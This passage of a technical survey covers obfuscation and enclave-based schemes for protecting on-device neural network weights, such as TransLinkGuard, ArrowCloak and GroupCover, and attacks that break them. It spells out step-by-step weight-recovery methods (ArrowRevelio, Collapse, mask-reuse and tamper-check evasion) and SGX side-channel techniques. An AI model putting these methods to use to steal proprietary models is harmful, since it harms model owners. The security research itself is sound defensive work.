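| | ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | ViT-Base, Food101 | BERT-Base, MNLI | GPT2-Base, MNLI | GPT2-XL, SST-2 |
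|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model in the enclave | 44.08% | 36.25% | 56.48% | 42.64% | 66.97% |
| TSQP | 86.77% | 81.83% | 82.73% | 73.29% | 95.18% |
| SOTER | 87.77% | 83.38% | 83.16% | 79.93% | 94.72% |
| ShadowNet | 89.50% | 84.61% | 83.43% | 81.08% | 94.95% |
| Tempo | 89.86% | 84.78% | 83.48% | 81.07% | 94.95% |
| TransLinkGuard | 89.89% | 85.56% | 83.58% | 81.15% | 94.95% |
| No protection | 92.76% | 91.49% | 83.91% | 81.15% | 94.95% |

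Averaged over all the combinations, the surrogates were 1.67 times as accurate as those trained against a model that ran entirely in the enclave, compared with 1.70 times with no protection. SOTER did slightly better than most because the attacker had to reconstruct the 20% of weights that stayed in the enclave. TSQP's penalty for resembling the public model also helped, most clearly for GPT2-Base on MNLI, where it lowered the surrogate's accuracy by about eight percentage points, but it still exposed most of what the owner wanted to protect.

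These designs had looked much safer in their developers' tests. In a common test, the attacker tried to train a working model from the disguised weights without unscrambling them first. When Wang and colleagues repeated this test, the surrogates were only 0.64 times as accurate as those trained without the disguised weights. An attacker would therefore do better to start from the public model than from weights left scrambled. But the test gives little evidence of how hard the weights are to unscramble.

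Fine-tuning with LoRA adapters didn't help the owner. In a separate test on three models that used LoRA, the surrogates were 1.66 to 1.70 times as accurate as under full shielding, compared with 1.75 times without protection.

Ziqi Zhang, a computer scientist, co-wrote all three of these attack papers, so confirmation from other researchers is valuable. In 2026 a group at Tsinghua University provided it in *Understanding the Security Boundary*, with an attack that also matches columns by direction. They included Qwen2.5-1.5B, a more recent language model, and tested it on three text classification tasks:

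| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MNLI | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | 72.36% | 67.58% | 69.53% |
| TSQP | 90.23% | 94.14% | 95.70% |
| TransLinkGuard | 89.65% | 92.97% | 96.29% |
| No protection | 91.41% | 93.75% | 96.68% |

Both studies tested models that choose from a fixed set of answers and have at most about 1.5 billion weights. Neither measured how well a stolen model writes long passages. But recovering the weights doesn't depend on the model's task, so there is little reason to expect a text generator to be safer if fine-tuning changes the direction of its weight columns as little as it did in these models.

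Regularly changing the secret order and scales wouldn't prevent this attack. Each column would still point in the same direction, so the attacker could match any one version of the weights with the public model.

### Models with no public ancestor

ArrowMatch needs public columns to compare with the disguised ones. If a company trained its model from scratch and never released it, the attacker has nothing that shows each column's original position or length. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler disguises may be adequate in this case, but they didn't test it.

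This could make permutation and scaling useful for models that TEESlice can't protect, such as a phone maker's own language model, but the benefit depends on the design. SOTER hides only one number per offloaded layer, so the attacker still sees every weight in its place and in the right proportion to the others. ShadowNet's shared masks are also a weakness here, because the first stage of the attack by Zhang and colleagues works without the public model, which they needed only to put the filters in order. A secret permutation with a separate scale for each column hides much more.

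The protection could also disappear later if the company released the pretrained model or a closely related one, because an attacker who had kept a copy of the disguised weights could then match the columns. Most owners start from a public model, so they can't keep the pretrained model private.

### Mixing columns within groups

The owner can hide a column's direction by combining the column with others. In the earlier example, the enclave could release the sum and difference of (3, 4) and (1, 0), which are (4, 4) and (2, 4). Neither points the same way as an original column. For the input (1, 2), the graphics processor returns (12, 10). The enclave then takes half the sum and half the difference of these numbers to get the correct output, (11, 1).

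Mixing all the columns of a large layer would make this recovery as expensive as the original multiplication. GroupCover therefore sorts the columns into *k* groups, mixes those within each group using a secret random matrix, and then shuffles the results. In the notation of Wang and colleagues, it releases

*W̃* = [*A*₁*W*⁽¹⁾, …, *AₖW*⁽ᵏ⁾]Π

where *W*⁽¹⁾ to *W*⁽ᵏ⁾ are the groups and *A*₁ to *Aₖ* are the secret matrices. To restore the output, the enclave reverses the shuffle and multiplies each group by the inverse of its matrix. If a layer has 768 inputs and outputs and the owner uses eight groups of 96, this takes 8 × 96², or 73,728, multiplications per input. That is one eighth of the work of the original layer, whereas undoing a scaling takes only 768 divisions. Smaller groups would be cheaper to restore, but they would mix fewer columns.

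The overhead is easier to accept in a convolutional network. A typical filter multiplies nine numbers from every input channel to produce one output value, so undoing the mixing takes little computation by comparison. Wang and colleagues left GroupCover out of their ArrowMatch tests because of its high overhead, although they list it as the only earlier scheme that protects directions.

Zheng and colleagues independently tested GroupCover on convolutional networks, using attacks adapted from GroupCover's own paper. The surrogates' accuracy was 1.14 times what an attacker could achieve with queries alone for GroupCover, compared with 1.95 times for ShadowNet, 2.25 for SOTER and 2.60 without protection. GroupCover therefore resisted a known attack much better than the simpler disguises did. On AlexNet, GroupCover processed 55% to 57% as many images per second as the baseline, which also split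 the work between an enclave and a graphics processor but presumably left the weights undisguised.

### MirageNet

The design that Zheng and colleagues proposed in January 2026 aims to make recovery cheaper. Its obfuscation scheme, ConvShatter, works on the filters of convolutional layers, which the paper calls kernels:

1. The owner creates a small set of shared kernels *P*₁ to *P_K* for each layer and gives each a secret coefficient *α*.
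2. The owner subtracts the weighted sum of the shared kernels from every real kernel *Wᵢ*, which leaves a "damaged" kernel *Bᵢ* = *Wᵢ* − Σ*αₖPₖ*.
3. The owner adds decoy kernels, then shuffles the kernels and the channels inside them.
4. The graphics processor applies all the kernels to the masked input without knowing which are which.
5. The enclave picks out the results for the shared kernels, adds them up using the secret coefficients, and adds this sum to the result for each damaged kernel. It also removes the input mask and restores the order.

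All output channels in a layer use the same weighted sum, so the enclave needs to calculate it only once per layer. On AlexNet, ConvShatter processed 69% to 73.5% as many images per second as the baseline and was 25% to 29% faster than GroupCover. It caused no loss of accuracy in any of the 12 combinations of network and dataset.

Surrogates trained against ConvShatter were only 0.56 times as accurate as those trained from queries alone, which means the attacks failed to extract anything useful. The result doesn't show that ConvShatter is safer than running the whole model in the enclave, because an attacker can always discard the disguised weights and use the public model instead. TransLinkGuard and the others also scored below 1 in the naive test, before ArrowMatch recovered their weights. The evidence for ConvShatter is somewhat stronger, since its developers also tried matching kernels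 by cosine similarity, gave the attacker up to 10% of the training data, and allowed up to 30,000 queries on CIFAR-100.

The ConvShatter paper is a preprint and looks unfinished. Its abstract contains a note to replace the figure for reduced overhead with the actual value, and its table of speeds covers only AlexNet. It describes the shared kernels in one place as mixtures of the layer's own kernels, which would make the scheme somewhat like GroupCover's mixing of filters, and in another as random, which would make them closer to ShadowNet's masks. Subtracting the same sum from every kernel in a layer is another form of reuse, and reuse was ShadowNet's main weakness. Other researchers don't appear to have tested the scheme, and it doesn't yet work with the attention blocks of transformers.

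### Cheaper mixing for transformers

*Understanding the Security Boundary* proposes a way of mixing the weights that takes little more time than permutation and scaling. Each released column combines two of the original columns, and the owner chooses the combinations so that undoing them takes equally little computation. The full scheme mixes the rows in a similar way and adds masks. In a test on one block of BERT-Base, the full scheme took 903 milliseconds, compared with 856 for a combination of the older techniques.

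Surrogates trained against this scheme were on average no more accurate than those trained from queries alone. But the researchers used the attack they had built for the older techniques without adapting it to this one, and they say they don't claim the scheme is secure in general.

*Game of Arrows* also proposes a replacement, ArrowCloak, which hides the directions by adding a secret vector to the columns.

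*Amulet* disguises the whole network, so the enclave handles only the input and the final output instead of restoring the result after every layer. It multiplies matrices by secret random matrices on both sides, which mixes rows and columns together. The non-linear functions would normally prevent this, so Amulet expands their inputs into larger matrices, disguises and shuffles those, and then reduces them again.

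In tests on networks from ResNet-18 to GPT-2, Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model but was eight to nine times as fast as running everything in the enclave. Its developers also present a proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original weights. Unlike in GroupCover, most of the extra time comes from the graphics processor's extra work on the enlarged matrices, while the enclave does very little.

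## Adding secret masks to weights and activations

Reordering and rescaling leave every column of weights pointing in its original direction, and ArrowMatch exploits this. An owner can change the directions by adding a secret mask to the weights before releasing them and having the enclave subtract the mask's effect afterwards. Designers first used masks to hide a model's inputs, which works well. Weights are harder to hide, because a mask that the enclave can remove with little computation has to follow a pattern, and in 2026 researchers showed that attackers can find that pattern.

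### Slalom hides the input

Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh designed Slalom for people who send private data to a server they don't trust. For a layer that computes *XW*, the enclave adds a random mask *R* to the input, and the graphics processor returns

(*X* + *R*)*W* = *XW* + *RW*

The enclave has already computed *RW* and only has to subtract it. According to *From Models to Services*, the enclave then checks the result with Freivalds' algorithm, which uses a secret list of random numbers. TEESlice uses the same masking and check. The masking hides the input as long as the enclave never reuses a mask.

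The graphics processor needs *W* itself for this calculation, so anyone who can read its memory can copy the model. This is acceptable on a server whose operator already has the weights and wants the customer's data, but not on a phone, where the attacker often supplies the input and wants the weights.

Designs that disguise weights often also mask the activations (the numbers that pass between layers), because an attacker who saw enough of a layer's true inputs and outputs could work out its weights by solving linear equations. But masking the activations protects the model only if the weights are also disguised.

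### Why weights need a cheaper mask

If the owner adds a mask *M* to the weights, the graphics processor returns *XW* + *XM*, and the enclave has to subtract *XM*. Because *XM* depends on the input, the enclave has to calculate it for every query. Slalom's enclave, by contrast, can prepare *RW* in advance because it knows *R* and *W* before any input arrives.

Removing a fully random *M* therefore takes as much work as the layer itself. Designers have reduced this work by using sparse masks, which change only a few weights, or low-rank masks, which change all of them but add multiples of only a few secret directions. A rank-one mask, the simplest case, adds some multiple *qᵢ* of the same direction *v* to every column. The enclave multiplies the input by *v*, which gives a single number, and then multiplies that number by each *qᵢ*.

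| Mask on a 4,096 × 4,096 layer | Multiplications per token to remove it |
|---|---|
| Fully random | 16.8 million |
| Sparse, 1% of the weights | 168,000 |
| Sparse, 0.002% of the weights | About 340 |
| Rank one | 8,192 |
| Rank ten | 81,920 |

The time saved is smaller than these counts suggest, because the enclave is slow. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, by researchers at Tsinghua University, reports timings for a layer of width 768 on an input of 768 tokens. Removing a rank-one mask took 3.05 milliseconds, a rank-four mask 9.51 and a sparse mask 7.43. The multiplication took only about 0.25 milliseconds on the graphics processor.

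NNSplitter uses the sparsest mask in the table and keeps the original values of the altered weights in the enclave. Magnitude moves the largest 1% of the weights into the enclave and leaves zeros in their place. Mathematically, this is also a sparse mask, because replacing a weight with zero is the same as adding its negative. In both designs, nearly every number in a column stays readable, so the column's direction hardly changes.

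LoRO, the language-model design by Xiong and colleagues, builds a low-rank mask by multiplying two narrow secret matrices, *A* and *Bᵀ*. The mask changes every weight, and the owner replaces it regularly. Xiong and colleagues had good reason to want every weight covered, because they had attacked permutation, scaling and sparse masks by comparing the disguised weights with a public model. But in a layer of width 768, a rank-two mask affects only two directions. An attacker who identifies them can read each column's unmasked components in the other 766 directions.

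### ArrowCloak

Wang and colleagues, who developed ArrowMatch, proposed ArrowCloak to stop it. ArrowCloak combines a rank-one mask with the older techniques. For each column *wᵢ*, it computes

*w̃ᵢ* = *pᵢwᵢ* + *qᵢv*

and then shuffles the columns. The scales *pᵢ*, the multiples *qᵢ*, the direction *v* and the order are all secret. The direction is itself a random combination of the layer's own columns.

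The earlier permutation example used the columns (3, 4) and (1, 0). A quarter of their sum, (1, 1), serves as the mask direction here. Without the scaling and shuffling, the owner adds the mask once to the first column and twice to the second, and releases (4, 5) and (3, 2). For the input (1, 2), the graphics processor returns (14, 7). The enclave multiplies the input by the mask direction to get 1 + 2 = 3, then subtracts 3 from the first number and 6 from the second to get the correct output, (11, 1).

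The mask worked against ArrowMatch, raising the average cosine distance between a released column and its public original from about 0.001 or less to 0.90, close to the 1.00 for unrelated columns. Surrogates were on average 1.10 times as accurate as those trained from queries alone, compared with 1.65 times for the best earlier design in each test. The ratio stayed at about 1.10 when the attacker had up to half as much data as the owner. Results varied by task, however. The surrogate for one image classifier reached 68.53% accuracy, compared with 51.92% from queries alone, so ArrowCloak may have leaked some information even to an attack it was designed to defeat.

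On the desktop computer with SGX, ArrowCloak took 42% to 50% longer than Slalom and slightly longer than ShadowNet. It was still 2.4 to 3.6 times as fast as running the whole model in the enclave. Undoing the disguise took 41% of the running time, more than any other step.

### The appeal to Learning with Errors

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights is as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which much modern cryptography depends. In LWE, someone picks a secret list of numbers *s* and publishes a random matrix *A* together with

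*b* = *As* + *e* (mod *q*)

where *e* is a list of small random errors. Without the errors, anyone could find *s* by ordinary elimination. With them, nobody knows an efficient method for suitably chosen sizes.

To make the connection, Wang and colleagues wrote the public weights as

*W*ₚᵤᵦ = *W̃H*⁻¹ + (*W*ₚᵤᵦ − *W*)

Here *W̃* is the released matrix, *W* is the private one, and *H* contains all the secret scales, masks and shuffling. The equation has the same form as LWE: a known matrix multiplied by a secret, plus an error, which here is the change that fine-tuning made. Wang and colleagues checked that this change roughly followed a normal distribution and was large enough, and concluded that LWE's hardness applied.

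*Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, by researchers at the University of Southern California and MIT, identifies several errors in this argument. The most basic is that it goes in the wrong direction. To prove that breaking ArrowCloak is as hard as solving LWE, Wang and colleagues needed to start with an arbitrary LWE problem and show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve it. Instead, they started with ArrowCloak and rewrote it to resemble LWE. An easy problem can have the same form as a hard one. For example, 2*x* = 6 is a polynomial equation, but it is easier to solve than polynomial equations in general.

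The arithmetic doesn't work either. LWE uses whole numbers, so Wang and colleagues multiplied every matrix by the same power of two and rounded. If that power is 1,024, scaling multiplies the product of two matrices by 1,024 × 1,024 but the other terms by only 1,024, so the two sides of the equation no longer match. Taking remainders doesn't fix this.

LWE also requires *A* to be uniformly random and the errors to be independent of it. In ArrowCloak, both come from the same private weights. The errors also often lack the required normal distribution. The fine-tuning changes passed the normality test in all 73 protected layers of a BERT model, but in only one of 48 in an image classifier and none of 256 in two image generators.

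A July 2026 preprint on another masking design, MOSAIC, by Chiang, Zingg and colleagues, found a related flaw in ArrowCloak's proof. A real LWE problem would require fresh random noise where ArrowCloak uses the fine-tuning changes, and the two results can be told apart. This undermines the proof but doesn't provide a way to recover any weights.

### ArrowRevelio: finding the shared direction

The California and MIT researchers found a way to recover them. Their attack, ArrowRevelio, works because ArrowCloak adds the same direction to every column of a layer. That direction combines many columns, so it is much longer than a typical column and dominates the released matrix. Shuffling doesn't hide the direction because it is the same in any order.

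The attack has four stages:

1. The attacker finds the direction in which the released columns vary most. This is a standard calculation, and it gives a close estimate of the mask direction.
2. The attacker removes whatever lies along that direction from the released columns and from the columns of the public pretrained model.
3. The attacker matches the remaining parts by direction, using each column exactly once, which reveals the secret order.
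4. For each matched pair, the attacker estimates the scale and the amount of mask, subtracts the mask and divides by the scale.

In the small example, the released columns are (4, 5) and (3, 2). Removing the part along (1, 1) leaves (−0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, −0.5). The original columns, (3, 4) and (1, 0), give the same results, so this step removes the mask. If the public columns are (3.1, 3.9) and (1, 0.1), they become (−0.4, 0.4) and (0.45, −0.45), which point in the same directions as the results from the released columns. With only two numbers per column, the attacker couldn't complete the fourth stage reliably, but a real column has hundreds of numbers and only two unknowns to estimate.

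In the first stage, the estimated direction was never more than 0.032 degrees from the true one across the protected layers of three models. The researchers also predict from their analysis that the estimate improves as layers get wider, provided that the columns don't largely cancel out when ArrowCloak adds them together. Larger models would then be easier to attack.

The researchers tested the attack on four classification or segmentation models, using ArrowCloak's released settings. Kvasir-SEG is a dataset of medical images in which the model must outline polyps, and its scores measure how well the outlined areas overlap with the correct ones.

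| Model and task | Column order recovered | Protected model's score | Copy's score | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |
| ViT, Kvasir-SEG | 99.92% | 89.61% | 87.58% | 98.35% |

They also recovered the full column order for two image generators. The copy's emoji had the same main subjects as the original's but different accessories, backgrounds and exact outlines. Small errors in the weights probably build up over the many steps such a model takes to produce an image.

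ArrowRevelio needs no outputs from the protected model and no training data, so an enclave can't stop it by limiting queries. On BERT, the attack took less than 12 seconds. The attacker needs the exact public model the owner started from. With a GPT-2 trained separately by other people, the attack recovered only 0.09% of the column order. But an attacker can easily try several candidate models, because the columns match far more clearly with the right one.

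The researchers also tested whether meeting Wang and colleagues' conditions would have helped. They built an artificial private model whose differences from the public one were normally distributed. ArrowRevelio still recovered 99.91% of the private model's column order.

### Using more mask directions

An owner could add many secret directions instead of one. The attacker can still find and remove them, but removing each one also removes part of the private weights. The test used BERT, whose weight matrices mostly have columns of 768 numbers. The last column of the table compares the arithmetic needed to remove the mask with the arithmetic needed to run all the protected multiplications inside the enclave.

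| Mask rank | Column order recovered | Agreement with the protected model | Enclave arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The task has only two possible answers, so 48.05% agreement is no better than chance. At this setting the mask protects the model's function, but removing it takes as much arithmetic as running the layers in the enclave, so the owner gains nothing by using the graphics processor. At rank 256, the enclave does half that arithmetic, but the copy still agrees with the original on three-quarters of the inputs. No setting in the table offers both good protection and a large saving, though the savings are measured in operations and actual times would depend on the hardware.

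### Collapse and the general form

The Tsinghua researchers attacked ArrowCloak in a different way, as one case of a much larger family. They showed that the weight disguises in seven published designs all fit the formula

*W̃* = (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π

where *S* is a sparse mask, *L* a low-rank mask, *D* a scaling of the columns and Π a reordering. Most designs use only one of the four.

The researchers also proved that combining these operations in any order, any reasonable number of times, always gives a result that fits this formula. Two reorderings are equivalent to one, two low-rank masks add up to another low-rank mask, and scaling after a reordering is the same as a different scaling before it. An owner therefore can't get a new kind of protection by stacking more of the same four operations. An attack on the full formula should threaten every design in the family.

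The Collapse attack exploits a common precaution. LoRO, SOTER and ArrowCloak periodically replace their secrets so that an attacker can't study one disguised version of the weights indefinitely. But each replacement gives the attacker another disguised version of the same private weights, and Collapse compares at least four of them.

The attacker first works out which columns in the two versions correspond. Suppose each version has a rank-two mask, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, the 64 released columns contain only 36 independent directions: 32 from the weights and two from each mask. Each column in one set that has no match in the other adds one more direction. The attacker can therefore line up the two versions by swapping columns and counting directions, without knowing any of the secrets.

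Next, the attacker separates the low-rank masks from the weights. From two versions, the attacker recovers everything about the weights except the parts that lie along those versions' mask directions. The attacker then gets the missing parts from another two versions with different masks.

The attacker is left with the private matrix, with its columns scaled and shuffled and perhaps a sparse mask added. As in ArrowMatch, the attacker restores the column order by matching the columns' directions with those in the public model. Weights unusually far from their public counterparts were probably changed by the sparse mask, so the attacker initializes them to their public values. The attacker then corrects the remaining errors by training briefly on the protected model's answers, using less than 1% as many examples as the owner had.

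The table gives the surrogates' average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task, some of which use Qwen2.5 language models with up to 1.5 billion weights. Surrogates trained from queries alone averaged 62.51%, and those trained with all the weights exposed averaged 91.11%.

| Design | Form of the disguise | Surrogate accuracy with Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | *W* + *S* | 90.54% |
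| Magnitude | *W* + *S* | Not tested |
| LoRO | *W* + *L* | 90.63% |
| TransLinkGuard | *W*Π | 90.59% |
| SOTER | *WD* | Not tested |
| TSQP | *WD* | 90.53% |
| ArrowCloak | (*W* + *L*)*D*Π | 90.33% |
| All four operations | (*W* + *S* + *L*)*D*Π | 89.97% |

Using all four operations together lowered the surrogates' accuracy by only about one percentage point compared with no protection. On one BERT model, Collapse lined up every column correctly and found more than 99% of the positions that the sparse mask had changed.

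The researchers ran each combination once and tested only how each design disguises its weights, not the complete systems. As with ArrowMatch, all private models came from public ones, and every task had a fixed set of answers. The sparse mask stayed the same in the main tests. The researchers describe how an attacker might cope if the owner replaced it too, but report no experiments on this.

A model owner using ArrowCloak can't stop both attacks by adjusting how often the secrets change. Frequent changes give Collapse the versions it needs, and ArrowRevelio can work from a single version even if the secrets never change.

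### Reusing prepared masks for activations

Both attacks require a public model for comparison. Saini and colleagues showed in February 2026 that even for a model trained from scratch, a secret reordering, as in TransLinkGuard, may not be enough, depending on how the enclave masks its activations.

TransLinkGuard's enclave masks each activation before putting its numbers in the secret order, so the attacker can't see the order. As with TEESlice, calculating the effect of each new mask takes as much work as computing the layer itself.

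Saini and colleagues measured how long it takes to calculate the effect of one new mask in Llama-3-8B. In each of the model's 32 layers, the masked matrix has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs and takes up 224 MB in the format that masking requires. The calculation took over 70 milliseconds per layer, or more than two seconds per token. With a 128-token prompt, the user would wait 187 seconds for the first word of the answer.

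An enclave could prepare masks in advance, as TEESlice proposes. But each token needs a mask for every layer, along with the mask's effect on that layer's output. These take up about 2.4 MB per token, so 128 MB of protected memory would hold enough for only 56 tokens. The enclave could encrypt a larger supply and keep it in ordinary storage, but it would still have to generate that supply. At Saini and colleagues' speed, preparing masks for a 500-token answer would take about 19 minutes.

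One shortcut is to prepare a small set of masks, say ten, and mix them in new random proportions each time. The enclave stores the effect of each mask and uses these to calculate the effect of any mixture. This reduced the wait for the first word to 3.61 seconds and the memory to about 0.7 MB per layer.

The mixtures all lie within the same ten directions, even though they look random. The attacker controls everything outside the enclave and can send it any activation. If the activation is all zeros, the enclave returns only a mask. After slightly more than ten such requests, the attacker knows all ten directions and can remove them from anything the enclave sends. The attacker then submits an activation with a single 1 in it and sees where the 1 ends up. Repeating this for each position reveals the whole secret order and therefore the weights.

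The attack always succeeded once the attacker had seen enough masks, and never before then. Recovering one layer's order took 14,346 requests and about six minutes for Llama-3-8B, and about 100 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. The reconstructed Llama-3-8B scored 82.34% on a set of school mathematics problems, the same as the original, and ran at 240 tokens per second instead of 18 because it no longer needed the enclave. Preparing more masks made the attack take proportionally longer but didn't prevent it, and neither did using a random selection of them each time.

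Saini and colleagues ran the attack on their own simulation of a system like TransLinkGuard. The published design calls for a one-time mask, but they broke the version they think a practical product would have to use. The attacker must also interfere with the calculation by submitting the zeros, which an honest-but-curious attacker, who only watches, wouldn't do.

Some enclaves try to detect tampering, but reuse can be a weakness here too. SOTER and TSQP hide test inputs among the real ones and compare the graphics processor's answers with known results. SOTER creates each test by mixing ten stored inputs. Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker who watches two separate sets of calculations can find the directions common to both, which are those of the tests. The attacker can then answer the tests correctly and falsify everything else. Slalom's check avoids this problem because its secret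 random numbers never leave the enclave.

### Proposed replacements

The Tsinghua researchers' own answer to Collapse is the scheme, described earlier, that mixes columns in pairs. The enclave also mixes the numbers in the input, and the owner builds the reverse of that mixing into the released weights, so the two cancel out. The full scheme releases

*W̃* = *M*₁⁻¹(*W* + *S* + *L*)*M*₂

where *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the secret mixing matrices. Each has only a few non-zero numbers per column, which keeps both the mixing and its reversal cheap.

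The researchers proved that this formula covers every combination of the old and new operations. The theorem describes the disguises an owner can build but doesn't establish how hard they are to break.

The only security test used the unmodified Collapse attack, and its results are slightly weaker than the average suggests. In some cases, the disguised weights made the surrogate much worse, with a ratio as low as 0.78. An attacker would then ignore the weights and use queries instead, so ratios below 1 should count as 1, which raises the average to about 1.06. The highest ratio was 1.31, for a small Qwen model that classified film reviews, but each test was run only once, so chance may have affected the result.

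The scheme took 903 milliseconds to run one block of BERT, compared with 923 for ArrowCloak. The graphics processor accounted for only about 5 of the 903 milliseconds. The prototype ran Python inside the enclave and passed data through a general-purpose connection, so a better implementation could probably reduce the remaining time considerably.

The Tsinghua researchers also point out a possible weakness in GroupCover, which mixes larger groups of columns. GroupCover chooses its groups by how close the columns are to one another. Fine-tuned columns stay close to the public ones, so an attacker might guess the groups from the public model.

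Amulet offers a stronger kind of evidence, a proof about the disguised weights themselves. The proof covers only what the released weights reveal, so an attacker could still train a surrogate on the model's answers. Amulet's speedup over running everything in the enclave was also larger than ArrowCloak's, although the tests used different models and hardware.

Accelerators with their own protected mode would make these masks unnecessary. According to *From Models to Services*, this mode adds less than 7% to the time of most language-model queries on NVIDIA's Hopper processors, and almost nothing for large models and long texts. But mature support for it is still largely limited to recent NVIDIA server chips such as these.

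## Side channels and flaws in the enclaves themselves

ArrowMatch, ArrowRevelio and Collapse recover disguised weights from the normal world, without looking inside the enclave. But every design also keeps secrets in the enclave, even if only the masks, scales and orderings that disguise the weights, and most developers assume that these secrets can't leak. *Amulet*, for example, assumes that users can observe only what enters and leaves the enclave.

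The obfuscation designs are the most vulnerable to a small leak. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, ArrowCloak depends on about 16,000 secret numbers. An attacker who learned them could restore all 16.8 million of the layer's weights exactly.

An enclave can leak information through side channels such as timing, power use and memory activity, even when its hardware works as designed. A flaw in its hardware or software can also let an attacker read its memory or keys directly.

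### Learning the architecture

Side channels reveal a network's architecture more easily than its weights, because the architecture determines how much work the processor does and in what order. Processors multiply large matrices in blocks, and the number of block multiplications depends on the sizes of the layers. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) used this to infer architectures from activity in the cache, the small, fast memory that programs on the same chip often share. *DeepCache* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) attacked models that a compiler had turned into standalone programs. The compiler arranges the calculations to suit the cache, and the resulting pattern reveals the type and settings of each operation.

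Power use also varies with the kind of layer a device is computing. *DeepTheft* (2023) presents an attack that uses the power readings Intel and AMD processors provide to software, so the attacker doesn't need to touch the machine. Liu and Wang (2024), in *Model Extraction Attack against On-device Deep Learning with Power Side Channel*, measured a Jetson Nano, a small computer for embedded AI. According to Huang and colleagues, their attack records the power use of known open-source models, trains a classifier on these recordings, and applies it to the target. It succeeded in up to 96.7% of cases in a "closed world", which usually means the attacker has already profiled the target's architecture, and up to 87.5% in an "open world".

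These attacks don't show that an enclave leaks. Park, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *DNN Latency Sequencing*, list Cache Telepathy, DeepCache and DeepTheft among the attacks developed without considering a TEE, and explain why some of them would be difficult to carry out against SGX. One common cache technique requires the attacker and the target to share memory, which SGX forbids. Intel has also updated its processors' microcode, their lowest-level software, to obscure the power readings when SGX is enabled. This may not be a complete fix. Modern processors adjust their speed to their power use, so an attacker can sometimes measure time instead.

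Park and colleagues recovered model architectures from inside SGX. SGX hides an enclave's memory from the operating system but lets the operating system interrupt the enclave. An attacker who controls the operating system can interrupt the enclave after almost every instruction and measure how long each one took. A long sequence of these timings shows which functions the program called, and this reveals the kinds of layers in the model because different kinds call different functions. The attack recovered architectures with 93.6% to 97.3% accuracy, depending on which of three machine-learning libraries the model used. With one library, it identified the number and types of layers and several of their main settings with 99.2% accuracy.

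The attacker needs control of the operating system but not physical access to the machine. They must also know which library and version the model uses, and have a copy of the program to study. A customer with an enclave on their own computer would usually meet these conditions.

A leak of the network's architecture matters most to a company that designed its own. It also helps attackers who want the weights, since most methods for recovering them require knowing the architecture first.

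### Recovering weights from an SGX enclave

The earliest side-channel attacks to steal weights required physical measurements. In *CSI Neural Network*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2018) recovered the layers, activation functions and weights of a simple, fully connected network from the chip's power use, electromagnetic radiation and timing. They needed instruments close to the chip, and the network was not in an enclave.

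*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) recovered weights from inside SGX using only software. The attacker controls the operating system and chooses the model's inputs, but doesn't need to see its outputs.

The leak comes from non-linear functions, such as the sigmoid function, that use the exponential function e^x. Standard software for e^x takes a shortcut when x is too large or too small for an ordinary result, which changes the number of instructions the processor executes. An attacker who interrupts the enclave after every instruction can count the instructions and see when the software takes the shortcut for a neuron. A neuron with a small weight needs a larger input to reach that point than one with a large weight, so the input at which the count changes reveals something about the weights. With enough such inputs, the attacker can calculate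 all the weights.

Spielman and colleagues attacked a small network that takes 11 numbers and predicts another. They recovered all 1,200 weights and biases in its first layer. After about 20 runs for each value, the average error was below 1%, although a few values were still far off. The attack needs about 24,000 runs in total, plus a short calibration. At the speed shown in a sample log, the runs would take four to five hours.

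Querying a model from outside is much less efficient than the SGX attack. Ito and colleagues needed about 390,000 queries for each weight or bias when they calculated the weights of small networks from their output labels alone. But they recovered nearly the whole network, while the SGX attack fully recovered only the first layer. The sigmoid function limits that layer's outputs to between 0 and 1, so the attacker can't send extreme values to the second layer. In another test network, Spielman and colleagues could narrow down the second layer's weights but not determine their signs.

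They suggest combining the two approaches but haven't tested this. An attacker would keep the recovered layer fixed and train the others on the model's outputs. The attack also hasn't been shown to work on convolutional networks or language models, although many language models use functions that depend on the exponential.

A query limit of 1,000 would stop this attack if the enclave could enforce it. MLCapsule's basic counter couldn't enforce the limit, because this attacker could also reset the counter with a rollback.

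### Encrypted memory that repeats itself

Some TEEs use deterministic memory encryption, which always turns the same value at the same address into the same encrypted value, or ciphertext. This is fast and doesn't need extra memory to keep track of changes. But if a program writes 0, then 7, then 7 again to one address, an attacker who can see the ciphertext learns that the first two values differ and the last two are equal, even though the attacker can't read them.

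Neural networks can leak information this way because their non-linear functions produce many identical values, such as the zeros from ReLU, even though intermediate results with many decimal places rarely match exactly. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HyperTheft*, found that the pattern of repeats contains enough information to build a working copy of a model.

One attack uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another. The attacker trains it on their own models, whose weights and memory patterns they know. Given the memory pattern of a protected model, the hypernetwork then produces weights for a surrogate that does the same job, without calculating the original weights. The attacker has to know what kind of input the model takes and whether it predicts categories or quantities, but doesn't need its architecture, its training data or any queries of their own.

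The target was AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV), which protects virtual machines on servers. The table gives the accuracy of the protected models and their surrogates for some of the image tests. Random guessing would be 50% accurate with two classes and 10% accurate with ten.

| Model and task | Protected model | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, chest X-rays, two classes | 90–95% | 86–89% |
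| ResNet, CIFAR-10, two classes | 90–95% | 78–82% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10, two classes | 90–95% | 79–88% |
| ResNet, ImageNet, ten classes | 90–95% | 68–73% |
| The same, with 21 surrogates voting | 90–95% | 91–94% |

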